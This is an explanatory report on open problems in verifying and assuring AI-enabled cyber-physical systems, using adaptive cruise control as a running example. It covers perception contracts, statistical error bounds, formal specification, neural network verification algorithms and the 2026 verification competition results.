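# Open problems in verifying, validating and continuously assuring AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

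## What AI-enabled cyber-physical systems are and why ordinary assurance falls short

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process, usually in a feedback loop. Cars, aircraft, robots, wind turbines and chemical plants all contain such systems. Sensors measure the state of the process, a controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as brakes or valves carry it out. Engineers call this a closed loop because the command changes the physical state that the sensors measure next.

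An AI-enabled cyber-physical system has at least one learned component in that loop, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The component may handle sensing, like a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images, or control. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares conventional and learned controllers for eight systems, including a wind turbine, a lane-keeping assistant and a rocket lander. In the system where one car follows another, the conventional controller predicts the motion of both cars a short time ahead at every step and chooses its command accordingly, while the learned controller acquires its policy by trial and error in simulation. Across the eight systems, the design models with learned controllers had on average 25.7% more core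 functional blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks, so there was more to check.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Continuous assurance means keeping that confidence justified throughout the system's service, as the system and its surroundings change. The well-established assurance methods for conventional software apply only partly to learned components.

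### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed and slows the car when it comes up behind another. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 12 benchmark problems in a yearly friendly competition for tools that prove properties of neural network controllers. The controller is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 s, it computes an acceleration command from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed.

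At the start the follower drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s (about 108 km/h) and the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with 79 to 100 m between them. The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s the gap must satisfy

gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × follower's speed

which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. Both cars obey the same equation of motion,

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

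where a is the acceleration, c the commanded acceleration and v the speed. In words, the actual acceleration approaches the commanded one with a lag of about half a second, and air drag takes off a little. One of the competing tools, CORA, proved in 3.2 s of computation that the gap rule holds from every starting state in those ranges.

The benchmark has no camera, and its network receives the true distance and speeds directly. A real car has to estimate them, so the running example adds a camera and a second trained network that finds the car ahead in each image and estimates its distance.

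### Verification, validation and conditions of use

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated specification. Validation is checking that the system, and the specification itself, serve the real need in the real environment. CORA's proof is verification. Validating the same rule is harder. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as finding out whether the cars collide within 5 s, and the formal rule is stricter because it requires a generous following distance. But the scenario is mild. From the closest starting positions, the equations give a gap of about 68 m after 5 s even if the follower holds 30 m/s and never reacts. Such a follower would break the rule only shortly before 7 s. The proof therefore rules out a controller that speeds up into the gap, but it is weak evidence that this one brakes well. This hardly matters in a benchmark for comparing tools, but in a product requirement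 it would be a serious defect that no verifier would report.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the adaptive cruise control of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph, the system is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake distant signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and sudden, unnecessary braking disrupts surrounding traffic. In early 2024, two of these cars in hands-free mode struck stationary vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, and three people died. NTSB found that the probable cause was the drivers' failure to watch the road, which the system requires them to do. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, did not act either. Even so, a cruise control that does not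 slow for a stopped car at 72 mph meets its specification, and only validation could have called that specification into question. NTSB does not describe the controller as a trained network, but the same point applies to any kind of software.

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) in which its makers intend it to operate. Ford's software enforces part of its domain by allowing hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways with visible lane markings, at up to 80 mph. Work zones alone did not switch off hands-free driving, and one of the two crashes happened in a work zone. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Leaving the operational design domain usually causes such a shift, but it can also happen well inside the domain, for example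 when a new shape of trailer comes onto the market or a camera lens ages.

Safety and security need separate treatment. Safety concerns harm from faults, errors and circumstances, while security concerns deliberate harm. In *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) describe the remote attack on an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which gave the attackers control of critical functions. They also describe cooperative cruise control, in which cars broadcast their speeds to one another and an attacker who falsifies the lead car's data can make the follower misjudge the gap. The distinction between safety and security changes what counts as good evidence. A weakness that shows up in one image in a billion may be tolerable if only chance can produce that image, but an attacker who finds the weakness can reproduce the image deliberately, for example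 by painting it on a road sign.

### Conventional software assurance

Aviation has one of the strictest versions of conventional software assurance. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, explain that standards such as DO-178C, the main one for airborne software, assume that engineers can specify the software's behaviour explicitly, trace it and check it with deterministic tests.

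For a cruise controller written by hand, engineers first write a requirement, for instance that the controller shall command braking whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 10 m plus 1.4 s times the car's speed. A reviewer then checks traceability by finding the conditional statement that implements the requirement and, for each line of code, the requirement that justifies it. A line with no such requirement adds behaviour that nobody specified. Finally, the engineers run tests derived from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of statements and branches that the tests executed. If no test reached a branch, either a test is missing or the branch is unnecessary.

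If the trained network takes its place, the gap rule is as easy to state as before and CORA could check it, but traceability is lost. Training has set fewer than two thousand numbers, yet no reviewer can point to the ones that implement the 1.4 s rule or pick out any that implement something unwanted. Structural coverage can still be measured, but it is uninformative because the code performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can give 100% coverage. Adding the camera makes even the requirement hard to state, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a car, and the training images end up serving as the definition.

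Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train a network on powerful machines and then run it on small embedded computers with different software, so the model used in flight can differ slightly from the one they tested.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has responded with "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected "errors in a data-driven learning process" and that the model also performs on new inputs. Much of the evidence now comes from data rather than code. Developers must show that their datasets cover the operational design domain and are correctly labelled, and that the model performs on independent test data and is robust to small changes in its inputs. How to show this is still partly unresolved. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives little guidance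 on translating operating conditions for the whole system into conditions for individual networks, so a traceability problem remains, though it now concerns the data.

ED-324, the joint European and American standard for airborne machine learning, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG 114* page gives 31 December 2026 as its target publication date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition covers only the less critical assurance levels, C and D. The working group has not yet agreed on levels A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. They also describe an early success in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace agreed on how a compact network that suggests cruising altitudes could meet existing rules. The case was deliberately easy, at level D and with a pilot who can disregard the advice.

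### Why an accurate model is not yet a safe system

Suppose the camera network finds the car ahead in 99% of the images in an open-loop test, where the network processes recorded images and a program scores its answers, but no car moves in response. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

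The 99% figure does not show when the misses occur. At ten images a second, a 1% miss rate could mean one missed image every ten seconds, which would do little harm, or ten in a row every hundred seconds, with the car travelling 30 m during that one-second gap. If misses were independent, the probability of a run of ten starting at any given image would be 10⁻²⁰. They are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical, and low sun or an oddly shaped trailer that causes a miss in one will probably cause a miss in the next. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises existing metrics for neglecting how perception develops over time. It cites a fatal crash in which a self-driving car's software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and changed the predicted path each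 time the label changed. A per-image score would not capture that sequence, although one crash cannot establish how often errors cluster.

Errors also propagate around the loop. If the camera network reads distances 10% too long, the controller receives a gap of 52 m when the true gap is about 47 m. The car then breaks the rule, even though every number inside the controller looks right. CORA's proof remains correct, but it assumes true distances and so no longer applies to this car. The car now follows more closely than its designers intended, so its next images come from a position that may be rare in the training data. Delay has a similar effect. Ranjbar and colleagues discuss perception networks split between the vehicle and a remote computer, where the larger remote network gives better estimates that arrive later. They find that safety depends on estimation error and delay together,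 and that closed-loop performance can degrade significantly even when each component appears correct on its own.

Feedback can also compensate for perception errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that a vehicle in closed-loop tests can re-plan to make up for an error, whereas open-loop evaluation does not show which errors would have mattered. A perception model's score can therefore make the vehicle seem safer or less safe than it is. Some control theorists include perception errors in their analysis. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models perception error as a random process and derives a condition under which the vehicle remains stable in the mean-square sense, which means roughly that its average squared deviation stays bounded. This average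 can be acceptable even if the vehicle deviates dangerously for a few seconds in rare cases.

Standard detection scores count all errors alike, whatever their consequences, so missing a car parked on the far side of the road lowers the score as much as missing the one straight ahead. *EPSM* (2025) notes that a system can score high on both precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the model reports) and still make misdetections that could lead to severe accidents. In simulated racing-car experiments, Ranjbar and colleagues used larger networks for the estimates that mattered most for safety, such as the car's sideways position on the track, and smaller ones for the rest. The car strayed less from its path than it did when more total computing power was poorly allocated. Ford's 65 mph threshold also rests on unequal consequences, since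 its engineers had to trade off false braking against failure to brake.

### Evidence before release and in service

Before release, developers can prove properties of a neural network or of the whole control loop, and they can test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. In service, monitors can detect conditions the model was not trained for, a trusted fallback controller can take over, and manufacturers can collect incidents from the fleet. A safety case combines all of this into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

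New international rules for automated driving require most of this. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved them in June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and monitor and report performance on the road. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, also lists a safety case among the draft's requirements. The part of the package that covers vehicle approval is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that this regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

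According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This approach departs from older vehicle rules and leaves much of the decision about what evidence is enough to the manufacturer and to the authority that judges the manufacturer's argument.

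## Stating what a learned component must do

To prove anything about a network, a verifier needs a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. Engineers can often write both when the inputs are physical quantities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a network that gives aircraft collision-avoidance advice from five measurements, including distance, angle and speed. The engineers who designed the software formulated nine properties for it, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

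The camera network in the running example receives pixels, and nobody can write a comparable property for pixels. A pedestrian's pixel values change with light, clothing, posture and distance, while a life-size poster at a bus stop can produce nearly the same values as a person standing there. A formula that told the two apart in every case would be a pedestrian detector, and developers train networks because they have no such formula. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, gives "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. It also calls for new specification languages, because existing ones do not capture what it means for a perception system to be correct.

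### Local robustness as a substitute

Verifiers therefore prove properties that do not depend on a definition of a pedestrian. The usual one is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. A network f is robust around a particular image x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures the distance between two images or two outputs. If ε allows each pixel's brightness to change by 1%, the property covers every possible combination of such changes, far more than any test could try.

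The definition does not compare the network's output with the true distance. A network that outputs "80 m" for every image is therefore perfectly robust, with δ = 0. If a network estimates 60 m when the car ahead is 52 m away, a robustness proof around that image establishes only that nearly identical images also give about 60 m.

It also covers very few images. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation, so specifications approximate them by small regions around the training images. Fog or an unfamiliar trailer changes an image by much more than ε, which puts the image outside all of these regions. Even a proof that covered every image would be about the numbers a network takes in and puts out, whereas the safety requirement is about cars. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding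 gap. Closing it requires proving that the network's property implies something about physical objects, and that this in turn implies the requirement on the whole system.

### The cruise-control rule in signal temporal logic

The requirement on the whole car is easier to state because it refers to distances and speeds. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that vary over time. It combines inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time: G[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b seconds from now" and F[a,b] means "at some moment" in that interval. Sasaki and colleagues give the cruise-control rule as an inequality to check over 5 s. In signal temporal logic it becomes

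G[0,5] (d − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0)

where d is the true gap in metres and v the follower's speed in metres per second.

The logic also assigns each run of the system a number, its robustness value, which has nothing to do with local robustness. For an inequality like this one, the value is the left-hand side. "And" and G take the minimum of the values they combine, "or" and F take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. The cruise-control rule therefore has the value

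ρ = minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 of (d(t) − 10 − 1.4v(t))

A positive ρ means that the car followed the rule throughout, and its value is the smallest margin in metres. A car that came within 48 m at 30 m/s would have a ρ of −4 m or lower. Engineers can use ρ to search for the runs that come closest to failure. They need to be careful when a specification combines different kinds of quantities, because the minimum of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second depends on the choice of units.

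A rule that covers only 5 s does not constrain what happens afterwards. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) derives a cruise-control requirement with no time limit. It starts from the condition 2Bp ≥ v², where p is the gap, v the relative speed and B the hardest available braking. This means the gap must be long enough for the follower to cancel its closing speed before contact. At least every 0.1 s, the network must choose an acceleration that keeps the condition true, and a proof shows that any controller that does so avoids a collision indefinitely. The example sets B to 100, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds, so it demonstrates the method but would not serve as a specification for a real car. It does show that a learned controller can have a complete requirement derived from physics. A network that takes camera images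 cannot get one this way, because its inputs are not physical quantities that appear in the equations.

### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees if its assumptions hold. In the running example, the camera network might guarantee a distance estimate within e metres of the truth, assuming daylight, a clean lens and a car no more than 120 m ahead. The controller would guarantee the gap rule, assuming estimates within e metres and brakes that deliver the commanded deceleration. The brakes would guarantee that deceleration on a dry road.

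These contracts together ensure a safe car only if every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from the operational design domain. If the domain includes rain, nothing supports the assumption of a dry road, and the car may break the gap rule even if every component meets its contract.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues use this reasoning to find out what a vision network must do. They split the system into a conventional part, M₁ (the controller and the vehicle's motion), and a perception part, M₂ (the camera and the network). If M₁ satisfies a safety property P whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P. They first check M₁ with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller. An algorithm then computes the weakest A, which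 allows every perception component that would keep the system safe and no others.

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to guide its taxiing. Their assumptions describe sequences of the network's estimates, so an assumption can allow an isolated error but forbid a dangerous run of errors. They consider it infeasible to prove that M₂ satisfies the assumption A, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the sensor and the weather precisely. Instead, they use A to monitor the network's outputs during operation and to extract properties for training and testing. The method therefore gives the network a definite requirement, but other methods must provide the evidence that the network meets it.

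### Deriving the camera requirement

The cruise-control contract still needs a value for e, the camera's allowed error. At the start, the gap is at least 79 m and the required gap is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, so the car has at least 26.7 m to spare. This calculation covers only the start, so allowing the camera that much error may not be safe.

The margin at a single instant doesn't show how much camera error is safe, because the error affects everything that follows. If the lead car brakes, the margin shrinks even if the follower holds its speed. A controller that reads the gap as 26 m too long may also speed up, which shortens the actual gap and lengthens the required gap. In steady following there may be no margin at all. A controller that aims for exactly the required 52 m, with a camera that reads 26 m too long, will settle 26 m behind the car ahead.

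The error has to go through the controller in the analysis, as it does in the car. The designer replaces the camera with an unknown signal m, the measured gap, about which the proof assumes only that |m − d| ≤ e at every control step. The task is then to prove the gap rule for every starting state and every signal of this kind, using reachability tools that compute all the states the car can get into. If the proof succeeds, the camera requirement follows:

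G[0,5] (|m − d| ≤ e)

Repeating the proof with larger values of e gives the largest error the tool can prove safe. These tools overestimate what the car can do, so a proof can fail even when the larger error is safe. CORA's proof for the benchmark is the case e = 0.

Designers can also choose a controller that tolerates more error. If the controller keeps the measured gap at or above 10 + 1.4v + e, the true gap satisfies the rule because it is at most e shorter. With e = 5 m, the car would follow at 57 m instead of 52 m when its camera was exact, and at 62 m when the camera read 5 m short.

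The benchmark controller receives relative speed as well as distance. A car with only a camera might calculate relative speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 s apart. If one reading is e too long and the other e too short, the speed is wrong by 2e/0.1, which is 20 m/s when e is 1 m. The contract therefore needs a separate bound on the error in the speed estimate. It must also state what the network outputs when it detects no car.

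### Perception contracts

A single error bound is crude because cameras usually measure nearby objects more accurately than distant ones. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a more flexible form, the perception contract, which specifies a set M(x) of acceptable perception outputs for each true state x of the system. For the fixed bound above, M(x) would be every distance from d − e to d + e.

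The contract must satisfy two conditions for a set R of safe states. Conformance means that for every state x in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x), the set of outputs the contract allows in that state. Correctness means that, given any output in M(x), the controller's command keeps the car in R. If both hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion, but conformance concerns images, so researchers can only check it against data.

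Miao and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with cruise control and lane keeping, using three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the controllers received true distances and lane positions. When trained networks supplied these values, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe, though they had deliberately chosen extreme conditions for the other five kinds of weather. They then used about 5,000 recorded examples to learn which true states could have produced each network output, and had the controller act on the most dangerous of those states. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average.

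In the remaining 12, the logged true state was outside the learned set, so conformance had failed. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, but the safety theorem requires 100%. The contract made the cause of these failures easy to identify, but only because the simulator recorded the true state, and a car on the road has no such record.

### Statistical error bounds

Nobody can prove conformance for all images, so some researchers put a statistical bound into the contract. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a set that contains the true value with high probability. They used it to land a quadcopter safely, which a controller without the set failed to do.

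Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) derive a guarantee for the whole system in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They record many runs and divide the possible states into regions, because perception error often depends on the state (e.g. images blur at high speed). For each region, they note the largest error in each run. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones, to choose a limit for that region that a new run will exceed with probability at most αᵢ. If these probabilities add up to α, all the limits hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. A reachability tool treats the limits as worst-case errors and computes a set of states that contains the real run with at least the same probability. The researchers demonstrated this on a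 simulated car climbing out of a valley and on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

The guarantee applies only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones and the equations of motion are right. If all the recordings come from summer, the guarantee does not cover winter driving. Geng and colleagues also record their runs with the controller they want to verify, so a new controller needs new data. This removes part of the appeal of contracts, which are supposed to let engineers replace one component without re-examining the others. Very small failure probabilities also require many runs. By the method's formula, a finite bound for a single region takes at least 99 runs at α = 1% and about a million at α = one in a million.

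A contract also does not cover what happens when a component breaks it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) makes this criticism and replaces the set of acceptable outputs with a probability for each possible output in each state. Analysts can then calculate how likely the whole system is to fail, if the probabilities are accurate for its operating conditions.

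### Symbolic interfaces and their weak point

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed building systems around explicit symbolic interfaces. Neural networks would turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, a structured description of objects, their properties and their relations. Conventional software would then reason about it. The interface would fix the vocabulary, units and coordinate system, and each entry would include its uncertainty, origin and the conditions under which it is valid. For the running example, an entry might read "vehicle, same lane, 61 m ahead, error at most 3 m, measured 0.08 s ago". The network would have to output "unknown" instead of a guess when its assumptions no longer hold.

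With such an interface, engineers can state the gap rule over named objects, and tests, proofs and monitors can use the same definitions. Zheng and colleagues also expect it to reduce repeated work, since a new version of a network might need only a check against the existing contract. They cite the example of *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which presents statistical error bounds as an interface of this kind.

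Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that the translation from images into symbols can go wrong. If the network leaves out a pedestrian, the software may reason flawlessly from a wrong description of the scene. They suggest checking that each translation preserves the information that matters for safety, but they list the theory needed for this among the open problems and expect to rely on testing where proof is impossible. Uncertainty labels do not help much with omissions, because a missing pedestrian has no entry to label. The interface would also need claims about empty space, such as "no person in this lane within 60 m", each with its own error rate. Such a claim is easy to read, but checking it against an image again requires someone to specify what a person looks like in pixels.

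### Who checks the specification

Writing formal specifications is slow, but language models can now draft them. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a system in which a language model translates traffic regulations into a restricted formal notation and other software builds driving tests from the result. They treat all of the model's output as a proposal, because a grammatically valid formula can still misstate the rule, drop an exception or add an unsupported assumption.

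Suppose a model drafts the cruise-control rule with F in place of G. The formula then requires an adequate gap only at some moment in the 5 s, and the starting gap is enough to satisfy it. A verifier would prove the formula for any controller, including one that then accelerates into the car ahead. Syntax and consistency checks would not catch the error. Engineers could catch it by evaluating the formula on runs that people had already judged, because a run that began from the benchmark's starting positions and ended in a collision would still satisfy the formula, with a score of at least +26.7 m. The people who judge the runs should not take their criteria from the model that wrote the formula, or they may repeat its misreading.

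Automatic checking works well when there is a formal reference to check against, such as when a model translates a program and a tool compares the translation with the original. But a requirement drafted from a person's intention has no such reference. In *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026) report that researchers at a March 2026 seminar considered language models useful for translating natural language into formal specifications, but warned against confusing this help with formal soundness.

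People have to decide whether the specification is right, and it is not settled who should decide. Farrell and colleagues would involve regulators, lawyers, standards bodies and everyone the system affects, as well as machine learning specialists who know what is feasible. These groups may want different things. A longer following distance gives the car more time to brake but encourages other drivers to cut in, and no proof can establish that 1.4 s is the right compromise. Zheng and colleagues list detecting and resolving conflicting requirements as an open research question.

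A specification that everyone accepts may still turn out to be wrong once the machine exists. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers had formalised 20 requirements. Experiments on a physical testbed showed that requirements which had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fully match what the hardware could do.

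## Proving properties of a neural network

A verification problem for a neural network f consists of a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

for every x in X, f(x) lies in S

For the cruise controller, X might contain every input with the follower's speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s, the distance between 40 and 45 m, and the car ahead up to 2 m/s slower. At that speed the rule requires at least 52 m, so S could be all acceleration commands of zero or less. A counterexample would be a combination of speeds and distance in X for which the network commands positive acceleration. Local robustness has the same form, with X a small region around one image. Such a proof covers a single command, and whether a sequence of commands maintains the required gap depends on the whole control loop.

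Given such a problem, a verifier reports that the property holds, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions, by which a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Engineers can tolerate some incompleteness, since an inconclusive result only delays them, but an unsound verifier may lead them to release a dangerous network.

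### Interval bound propagation

Most verifiers are designed mainly for networks built from ReLU neurons. Each such neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. To get the largest possible z, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. If z lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The property holds if the network's final output range lies inside S. The whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

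The bounds are often too loose. Take the tiny network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

and suppose the safe outputs are y ≤ 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives y a range of 0 to 2 and cannot prove the property. In fact y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The method added the maximum of the first term, which occurs at x = 1, to the maximum of the second, which occurs at x = −1, and x cannot have both values at once. In a deep network such overestimates build up from layer to layer.

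### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It bounds the neuron by straight lines instead of constants. When z can be negative or positive (l < 0 < u),

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the values of ReLU at l and u. In the example, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. If z cannot change sign over X, the neuron is called "stable", and its ReLU needs no approximation because it is exactly linear over X.

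*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the leading tools use this idea. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds through the network and adjusts α by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks, until the bounds are as tight as it can make them. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which express each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so opposite dependences on the same unknown cancel as they did above.

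Relaxation fails on slightly different networks. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range, the true maximum is 0.5. At x = 0.5, however, the upper line allows the first term to be 0.75 while the second is 0, so the best upper bound from relaxation is 0.75. A verifier that uses only relaxation cannot prove y ≤ 0.6, even though this inequality is true.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If the verifier splits the first example at x = 0, ReLU(−x) is zero on the right half and ReLU(x) is zero on the left. Plain intervals then bound y between 0 and 1 on each half, which proves y ≤ 1.5. The same split also works for the second example. On the left half, both neurons output 0. On the right half, the first outputs exactly x and the second at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.

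The verifier keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. When a network has few inputs, like the five of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the verifier can halve the input ranges. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so tools usually split on neurons instead. They choose a neuron and assume z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other, which makes that neuron linear in both.

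A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is practical only because good bounds settle most cases after a few splits. The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Exact solvers and the worst case

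Another approach hands the whole network to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver needs the network as linear inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output a, these are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ either 0 or 1

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and δ = 0 forces a = 0, so the encoding describes ReLU exactly. Satisfiability solvers represent the same choices as Boolean variables. When NeuralSAT, for example, finds that a combination of neuron signs is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids that combination later. Many exact tools run bound propagation first because each neuron it finds stable removes one choice.

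Exact methods are complete in theory, but they can be extremely slow. Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, without its running time growing exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

Checking whether any input to a ReLU network produces a given output is NP-hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, plus neurons that reject values between 0 and 1, finding an input that produces the required output means solving the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

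One competition benchmark consists of 100 networks built on this principle, half of them from puzzles with no solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100 networks, whose puzzles had up to 100 variables, while PyRAT proved only 39 of the 50 built from unsolvable puzzles. NP-completeness means that no tool can be guaranteed to be fast on every network (unless P = NP), but it is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take.

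### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

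Thirteen tools competed in July 2026. On the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Its team had won four times by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*), and this was its sixth win in a row. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new entrant, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

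α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. That figure needs two qualifications. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters (trained numbers), and without it the share is 91%. "Settled" also includes properties that turned out to be false: the tool produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The 2025 competition had almost the same rules but only seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, and finished ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, according to the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and in 2026 they admitted several harder ones that had been in a secondary track the year before. The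 slightly lower share in 2026 therefore does not mean the tools got worse.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some benchmarks with a bearing on vehicles, aircraft or vision, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
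| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

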